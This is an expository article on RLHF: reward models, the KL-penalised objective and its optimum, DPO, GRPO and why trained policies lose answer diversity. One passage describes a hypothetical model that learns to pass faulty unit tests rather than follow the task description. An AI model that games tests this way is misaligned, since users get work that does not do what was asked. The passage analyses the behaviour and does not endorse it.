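# What policies RLHF produces, and how trained models are inspected to find out

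## How RLHF trains a model, and three meanings of "converge"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning (trial and score), with the second network scoring its answers. Early work applied the idea to Atari games and other control problems. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard method for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT followed with nearly the same one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions up to September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's long first run on web text.

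People who ask what RLHF "converges to" can mean three different things, which are hard to distinguish without knowing the training steps.

### From web text to a reward model

The first training run, pretraining, teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to generate text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

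Next, supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains on example conversations. It counts errors only on the reply, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. The InstructGPT recipe needed roughly 10,000 examples. From this point on, it helps to think of the model as a policy, a rule that takes a prompt x and assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, and later training keeps the policy close to it.

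Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give two reasons not to simply go on imitating good answers. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

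The comparisons train a reward model. This is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to tie those numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the dataset.

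The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to that prompt. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one underlying scale of quality. Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in values, expertise and attention, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted reward. The preferences a reward model learns may therefore not match those of any particular person.

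### The reinforcement learning step

Next, a training loop draws a prompt, samples one or more answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. It then repeats these steps with the updated policy. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts in this stage. The usual setup treats a whole answer as one action with one score, however many tokens it contains.

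The written objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and answers from the policy itself, and the KL term is likewise averaged over the prompts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model adds log 10, about 2.3, to that average each time it turns up. The number β sets the price: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves more room for reward.

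The penalty is useful for two reasons. First, the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and a policy far from π_ref produces answers unlike them. Second, even an accurate reward can be too narrow. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy that maximises only a "safety reward" tends to decline every question. With the penalty, the objective has an exact mathematical solution that is much less extreme than always giving the top-scoring answer.

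No one can compute that solution directly over all possible texts, so training approaches it by many small updates. Each update multiplies the direction in parameter space that would make a sampled answer more probable by the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. The common algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of an update.

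Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward at each token and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed in the favoured direction by more than a fixed fraction ε, the gradient for that token drops to zero. This limit compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the original model. Since each new batch comes from an updated policy, the limit slows drift from the original model but doesn't cap it.

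Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the additional network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four passes a test, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

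Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling loop. It belongs to the same family of methods, though strictly speaking it is not reinforcement learning.

### Where the score comes from now

The update does not depend on how the score was produced, so anything that turns an answer into a number can serve as the grader. Developers have used many kinds of grader since 2022.

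One alternative is a verifiable reward, where a program runs unit tests on the model's code or checks its final answer against a key, and returns 1 or 0. Tülu 3 used this in 2024 for a small last stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 made it the main part of training, with a long run on reasoning problems, and finished with a stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

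Another alternative is to use a language model as the judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two answers according to a list of written principles, and its choices replace human labels. Newer systems often give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that are marked separately and added up to a score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers who publish technical reports. It adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

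*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on its own model, describes a current training recipe very different from InstructGPT's. Rule-based checks and test cases score the tasks that a program can verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a "generative reward model" that grades answers against rubrics. This grader is the policy network itself, which reinforcement learning trains both to answer and to judge. The recipe still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but this is the developer's own assessment, and a grader with the same weights as the policy might also have the same blind spots.

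The final stage of training also varies. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models, then replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Lambert describes similar final stages at Xiaomi and Nvidia, but notes that laboratories are far from unanimous. Where a developer works this way, reinforcement learning shapes the specialists, and users get the student model trained to match them.

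A finding from an experiment with one kind of reward largely applies to training with another if it concerns the update step they share. For example, updates should make high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the grader. Findings about a particular grader's faults generalize less well, because a reward model that favors long, flattering answers has a different weakness from a test suite that passes a hard-coded result. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference reward models as broadly applicable but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check. Rubrics can grade more than such checks can, but they depend strongly on the judge's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

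The training conditions also differ. The main problem with human preferences is that the labels are noisy and inconsistent. Liu and colleagues explain that verifiable rewards give a cleaner signal, but successes may be so rare that the main difficulty is finding any. Many reasoning runs also drop the KL penalty, which changes the objective. A claim about "what RLHF does" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what computed the reward and whether there was a KL penalty.

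### Three questions inside "what does it converge to?"

Someone who asks what RLHF converges to may mean the optimum, which is the policy that maximises the written objective. The reward, β and π_ref determine this policy mathematically, so finding it doesn't require a training run.

Or they may want the endpoint, the policy that a particular run reaches after finitely many updates on finitely many prompts. Here "converged" often means only that scores have stopped rising. According to Lambert, DeepSeek ran R1's large reasoning stage "until convergence" on a set of benchmarks. Scores can stop rising because the policy has reached the optimum or because it is stuck far from it.

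*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance between the optimum and the endpoint of training in a simplified setting, where the true reward is available and is a weighted sum of known features. Part of the bound shrinks with the number of prompts and part with the number of training steps. Halving the part that depends on steps takes 16 times as many steps with exact gradients, and 256 times as many with the noisy gradients used in real training. These are worst-case guarantees, not measured speeds, and real reward models are not linear in known features. Still, the bounds give little support for assuming by default that training ends at the optimum.

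The remaining question is what inside the model produces the behaviour, and neither the objective nor the reward curve settles it. Suppose two models are trained on programming tasks with unit tests as the reward. The first chooses programs based on whether they do what the task description says, and the second based on whether they will pass the tests. As long as every test suite in training checks exactly what its description says, the two models write the same programs and earn the same rewards. If they are then given a task whose description says to sort a list in ascending order, but whose faulty test expects descending order, the first model sorts in ascending order and fails the test, while the second sorts in descending order and passes.

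A numerical example in the linear setting shows the same thing. Each program has two features, "fits the description" and "passes the tests", each 1 or 0. A policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each program by e raised to a weighted sum of the two features, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In training the features always agree, so only the sum of the weights matters, and weights of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) give identical policies on every training prompt. On the sorting task the features disagree. If the reference model finds the two programs equally likely, the (3, 0) policy favours the ascending sort by about 20 to 1, and the (0, 3) policy favours the descending sort by the same ratio.

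Li and colleagues prove a general result that covers this example. When the prompts are varied enough to exercise every combination of features, the true weights are, with high probability, the only point within a bounded region where training can settle. Without that variety, recovering the true weights is impossible, and they regard this as the realistic case. More training steps on the same prompts would not help, since both policies in the example already have the same training score and gradient.

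The theorem shows that the training score alone cannot establish which mechanism a model has learned. Telling the two programmers apart requires finding a task on which the description and the tests disagree, or examining their internals. But the theorem concerns weights in a linear formula, and a claim about the goals of a large network would need much more support. It does not show that real training runs produce the second model, or that such a model would be reward-seeking in the full sense of choosing actions because of what it believes its grader rewards.

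## The policy that the training objective asks for

The RLHF objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Exactly one policy maximises it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model, and β controls how strong the reweighting is.

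### Deriving the optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full, following earlier work. It treats each prompt separately. For one prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all answers y. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

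J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, except that the bracketed numbers don't add up to 1. Their sum is Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) turns them into the proper distribution π*, and the correction comes out as a separate term:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest at π = π*, where it equals β log Z(x). Any other policy falls short of this maximum by β times its divergence from π*. This divergence is different from the one in the penalty.

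Z(x) drops out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp( (r_a − r_b) / β )

Only the difference in reward matters, so the constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined has no effect on the policy. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the reward's scale is also known.

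### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives A the highest probability and C the lowest.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 |

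At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e and e², or about 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, and dividing by the total, 2.154, gives the fourth row. B is the most likely answer even though C has the highest reward, because the reference model assigns C a much lower probability. At β = 0.25 the multipliers for B and C grow to about 55 and 2,981, and C gets nearly all the probability.

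π* is a compromise between leaving the reference model alone and always answering C, and it scores higher than either. At β = 1, the objective is 0.50 for the reference model, −0.30 for always answering C, and 0.77 for π*. Each answer's reward minus the penalty for its change in probability, β log(π*/π_ref), is also 0.77 for all three answers, so moving probability between them would not improve the objective.

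Now suppose B and C both earn a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 at β = 1, and 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24 at β = 0.25. As β shrinks towards zero, A's probability approaches zero, while B's and C's approach 0.75 and 0.25. B stays three times as likely as C, as in the reference model, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's variety among equally rewarded answers however small β is.

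But the incentive to keep that variety can be very weak. When β is small, a policy that always answers B scores about 0.29β below the maximum. At β = 0.01, that is about 0.003 points of reward, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) claims that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. This is right for policies that score almost as well as the optimum, but too strong for the exact optimum when the other good answers score equally well, because the optimum keeps them all in proportion.

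Pan and colleagues reach their claim by looking for the policy that stays closest to the reference model while its average reward meets a fixed floor. The solution has the same form as π*, so the RLHF optimum is also the smallest change to the reference model, measured by KL divergence, that achieves its average reward. They then maximize entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, instead of closeness to the reference model. The reference model drops out of the solution, which becomes exp(λr)/Z for some constant λ, so B and C would be equally likely and the reward alone would have to rule out every bad text. Pan and colleagues point out that dropping the reference model helps or hurts depending on how good it was.

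If a verifiable reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β is 0.1, the formula raises the probability of each passing answer relative to each failing one by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. A reference model that passes a test 1% of the time therefore gives an optimal policy that passes about 99.6% of the time. The relative probabilities of the passing answers stay the same as in the reference model.

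At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, and any policy that always passes maximises the objective, including one that gives a single memorised solution to each prompt. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, shows a GRPO run on the OLMo-2-7B model with a verifiable reward and β = 0. The lecture also explains that the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep the policy's divergence near a chosen target. Each change in β also changes π*.

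### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update of the reference model on the reward, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

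Their appendix makes this exact for rewards that are never positive. Suppose r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive, and a text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its weight before rescaling. In general, the probability is raised to the power 1/β, so a smaller β penalizes the same text more. At β = 0.1 it keeps 0.5^10 of its weight, or about 0.001, which is the chance that ten independent judges would all approve the text if each had a 50% chance of approving it.

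If the evidence rules out some texts entirely, sampling from the reference model and discarding those texts gives samples from the posterior without any training. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate the target, and Korbak and colleagues think it is important to separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A model may behave badly because π* was a bad target or because training failed to reach it, and these two problems require different fixes.

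Without the KL penalty, the objective has no prior and is average reward alone. The best policy then puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, because an average is highest when all the weight is on the highest scores. They consider it a flaw in the objective, and argue that one would not want a language model to produce only the highest-scoring text, even if that text truly were the best.

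A commenter on the forum version of the paper disagreed, arguing that the best action is not random, so in practice one should often want a deterministic policy that gives the answer that looks best. Someone who wants several different attempts at a problem can reward that directly by scoring each attempt on whether it succeeds where the earlier ones failed. On this view, staying close to web text is a shortcut for people who have not yet written down what they want. The commenter still thought the penalty was useful in practice because it keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

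The reply was that assuming a perfect reward model may be unrealistic. Web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values. If that text is roughly right, the reward model only has to be right about adjustments to it, on texts that resemble it. A good Bayesian also does not drop a prior because of one fallible source. Another participant doubted that people would ever give good feedback on questions as hard as whether a statement is true, and therefore thought that staying close to existing data was an important protection.

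That reply defends the penalty well, but it rests on distrust of the reward, while the paper's claim was about a perfect reward. Whether that stronger claim holds depends on what a reward can express. A function that scores one answer at a time can't reward variety across answers, so another part of the objective has to. The case for randomness is much weaker if a designer scores whole sets of answers or puts earlier attempts into the prompt. The remaining argument is Korbak and colleagues' point that a model's full distribution over answers also gives a measure of its uncertainty, which is lost if the model always gives the same answer.

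### What the optimum does with divided opinion

So far the rewards have simply been numbers. In RLHF they come from people who disagree, and the optimum treats disagreement in a way that few would choose on purpose. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the case of two answers. Suppose a share p of raters prefers y and the rest prefer the alternative. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly under the Bradley-Terry formula makes exp(r) for the two answers stand in the ratio p to 1 − p. The optimum raises exp(r) to the power 1/β, so

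π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the reference model assigns equal probability to the two answers, the policy gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises those shares to a power between 10 and 100.

| Raters' split | Majority answer at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
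|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If the reference model favours the minority's answer, the shift towards the majority's answer is partly offset. With a 60 to 40 split and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 58, so if the reference model favoured the minority's answer by 10 to 1, the trained model would still favour the majority's by nearly 6 to 1.

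The result extends to more than two answers if a single scale of quality can describe the raters' choices. The relevant share is then the fraction of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer about 99.996% of the time, so even people who ask repeatedly would rarely see the others.

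The loss extends beyond opinions. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses them about once in 59 attempts. They also suggest that when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy uses one of them nearly all the time. If raters are exactly indifferent, though, the two words have equal rewards and keep the reference model's ratio. A slight preference shifts that ratio by an amount that depends on β, as the top row of the table shows.

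Calibration suffers for the same reason. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. An optimal policy that turns a 60% preference into a 98% probability will give its answers high probability whether or not they are right. Slocum and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities a Mistral-7B model gave to multiple-choice options with its accuracy on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Preference training made the model's calibration clearly worse on both benchmarks.

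The same arithmetic can also help. If raters disagree mostly by mistake and each picks the better answer 60% of the time, a policy that picks it 98% of the time has averaged out their errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues accept this. In the dataset they used for part of their work, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. The formula cannot separate noise from real differences in values, because both enter it as the same number p.

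Their proposed remedy, *Soft Preference Learning*, splits the KL penalty in two. The divergence equals the policy's cross-entropy with the reference model minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy grows as the policy's answers become less likely under the reference model. The standard objective gives both parts the weight β, while Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight α. The optimum for two answers then becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). At α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a 60 to 40 split turns into 88 to 12. At α = 1 the raters' shares are unchanged, but the exponent on the reference model falls to 0.1, which shrinks a 3 to 1 preference in the reference model to about 1.1 to 1. In the Mistral experiments, values of α somewhat above β improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while quality declined at large α. The gains may not carry over to every model,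 since Pan and colleagues tested the method as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it gave the least diverse answers of all the methods they compared.

### Reading the reward back from the policy

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference model can recover the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the three-answer example at β = 1, C's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.343. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.23, and the prompt-dependent term, β log Z(x), is 0.77. Their sum is C's reward of 2.

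Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this identity. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x), the part nobody can compute, cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices written entirely in terms of policies:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp( β log( π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x) ) − β log( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) ))

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, with the policy's log ratio in place of the score. The fitted policy is by construction optimal for the reward it implies, so no separate reward model is necessary. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

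Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more wrong the implied rewards are, the more weight the pair gets. If they score the rejected answer 3 points above the preferred one, the weight is about 0.95, and if they score it 3 points below, the weight is about 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

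DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum in theory, but they may produce different policies. In a test with movie reviews and a known reward for positive sentiment, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. If every recorded comparison between two answers favors the same one, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between their implied rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, whatever the value of β.

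The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a mathematical relationship between policies and rewards. Any policy that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), whether it is a carefully trained assistant or a model with random weights. We therefore can't infer from a policy maximising some reward that the network represents reward internally or chooses its answers because of it.

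### What the derivation assumes

The proof lets π be any distribution over answers, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps on one prompt can disturb the answers to another. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent π*. The objective also doesn't constrain answers to prompts that never occur in training, so behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

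The derivation also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, without describing how. A training run learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a billion attempts, and that answer scores 3 points more than any other. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time, but a run that starts from the reference model will probably never sample it.

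The derivation holds for every reward function r, including one that overrates flattery or misreads a test result. An error in the reward changes π* exactly as a real difference in quality would. At β = 0.1, if the reward model scores an answer 1 point too high, the odds of π* producing that answer rather than a correctly scored one are multiplied by about 22,000.

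## Why training ends at a different policy

Even if the reward is right about every answer, training can miss the optimum because it learns only from answers the policy samples, it stops after finitely many updates, and the network cannot represent every distribution. The usual result is mode collapse, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few of many good answers.

### Learning from the policy's own samples

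In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that if correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and there is no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss on a batch is the same as the supervised fine-tuning loss on the batch's correct answers. The policy learns to imitate its own correct answers, then generates a new batch and repeats the process. Unlike a fixed dataset, the new batch can include correct answers that the earlier policy missed.

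Training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never samples. In groups of 16 samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. When a rare correct answer is absent, it usually loses probability, because the correct answers in the group gain some and all probabilities must sum to 1.

Training also slows down before it reaches the optimum. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group if every answer in it passes. At a pass rate of 99%, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16. The score curve flattens, and the policy largely keeps whatever mixture of correct answers it has at that point.

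### When every correct policy scores the same

Without a KL penalty, a right-or-wrong reward turns the objective for a prompt into the total probability of a correct answer:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x), summed over the correct answers y

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that gives only correct answers is a stationary point of this objective, meaning that the gradient offers no direction of improvement. This is because J cannot exceed 1, and every such policy reaches 1. If the prompt asks for a prime number below 10, a policy that always answers 7 scores the same as one that gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often.

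The updates therefore decide which of these policies a run ends at. For two correct answers a and b, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in log( π(a)/π(b) ) in one GRPO update:

η · A⁺ · K · ( π(a) − π(b) )

Here η is the effective learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer and K is the number of samples. The change is positive whenever a is more likely than b. Suppose a has a probability of 40%, b has 10%, and wrong answers have the remaining 50%, which makes A⁺ equal to 1. With K = 16 and η = 0.01, the log ratio rises by 0.048, so the odds go from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1. The wider gap then makes the next step larger.

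If a and b start out equally likely, the expected change is zero, but a batch rarely contains the same number of each, and the one with more samples gets ahead. Lochab and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability exactly. When one correct output started ahead, it took over, and when all outputs started equally likely, an arbitrary one took over.

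A⁺ shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, so this drift happens mainly while some answers still fail.

### Diversity falls even at perfect accuracy

Plain policy-gradient training, which doesn't subtract a group average from the reward, keeps narrowing the policy after every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues prove this for path-finding, where a model must name a route from one node of a graph to another. Let U be the distribution that gives every valid next node the same probability, and π_t the policy after t updates. Once the policy has no probability left on invalid nodes,

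KL( U ‖ π_t ) ≤ E[ KL( U ‖ π_{t+1} ) ]

The left side is zero when the policy is perfectly even and grows as any valid node becomes rare. So, on average, an update never makes the policy more even.

Training ends at a different policy because of sampling noise. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 50%, and each update uses one sample. If the sample is the first answer, its probability might rise to 60%, and if it is the second, the first answer's probability might fall to 40%. The first answer's probability is still 50% on average, but either update makes the two probabilities less even. Once an answer becomes rare, training seldom samples it, so it has few chances to recover.

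In the accompanying experiment, a one-layer transformer learned routes through a random graph of 100 nodes. It was first fine-tuned on example routes for about a fifth of the reachable pairs of nodes, then trained by policy gradient on the same pairs. Accuracy on those pairs reached 100%. The number of distinct correct routes in 100 attempts kept falling, until the model gave only one route per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose, then declined as the variety disappeared.

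A KL penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs. Wang and colleagues show that, with the penalty, training can settle only where each next node has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

π_ref(node) · exp( p/λ )

where p is the chance that the node leads to a valid route and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second case resembles the formula for π*. The zero case means that a run can also settle at a policy that omits a valid node altogether. A real network never reaches exactly zero, but it can get close enough that training stops sampling the node.

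### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Even a small KL penalty makes some correct policies score higher than others. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model.

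A language model that writes one token at a time may be unable to represent this distribution, and training then has to choose among imperfect policies. For two policies π and π′ that answer correctly with probabilities μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [ KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) ]

As β shrinks, accuracy increasingly outweighs divergence from the reference model. Dymetman compares policies on a prompt with five possible answers, three of them correct. The first policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference model are about 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

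A network can memorise one correct answer more easily than it can keep thousands of them in the right proportions. Dymetman therefore predicts qualitatively, without a formal guarantee, that a small β tends to push training towards one or a few correct answers.

In a small experiment that illustrates this, a model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An answer is valid if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot compare the last token with the first.

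| β | Where the trained model's probability went |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

The limits of the bigram model explain only part of this collapse. To always produce valid sequences, a bigram model must tie each middle token to a single first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. It can produce three by always copying the previous token, which gives 000, 111 and 222. Training ended at 000 alone, although a mixture of these three in the reference model's proportions scores higher on the objective. Both policies are always valid, but the mixture is closer to the reference model.

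So the model's limits explain the loss of six valid sequences, and the optimisation explains the loss of two more. Dymetman also tried a model that sees both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered model exactly. It also collapsed at small β, but much less when training started from a solution found at a moderate β.

An alternative is to train the model to cover the filtered model's distribution, by minimising the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. In this example, the best bigram model by that measure keeps its variety, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, against about 35% for the reference model, so few designers would want it.

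### How much variety real runs lose

Kirk and colleagues' 2023 work on summarisation is the usual early reference for loss of diversity after RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites it alongside later findings of the same loss in reasoning and open-ended writing, then tries to find where in training the loss occurs. Across 15 tasks, it applies four measures of diversity to 13 models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers release checkpoints from every training stage. Two branches of the family go through the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data and lose different amounts of diversity, so the training method alone can't determine how much is lost. The loss is also in the models' weights, and writing out reasoning before an answer does not account for it.

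Researchers often measure variety indirectly on problems with checkable answers, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Lochab and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, UCPO, which keeps the total advantage of the correct answers the same but gives a larger share of it to the less likely ones. They trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

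| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Models trained with UCPO solved 3 to 5 percentage points more problems in 64 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2 points for the smallest model and hardly at all for the others. In the correct solutions, 21.5% of equations appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem, compared with 18.2% for GRPO. Simply rewarding entropy lowered that share to 15.4%, so a policy can be more random without finding more ways to solve a problem.

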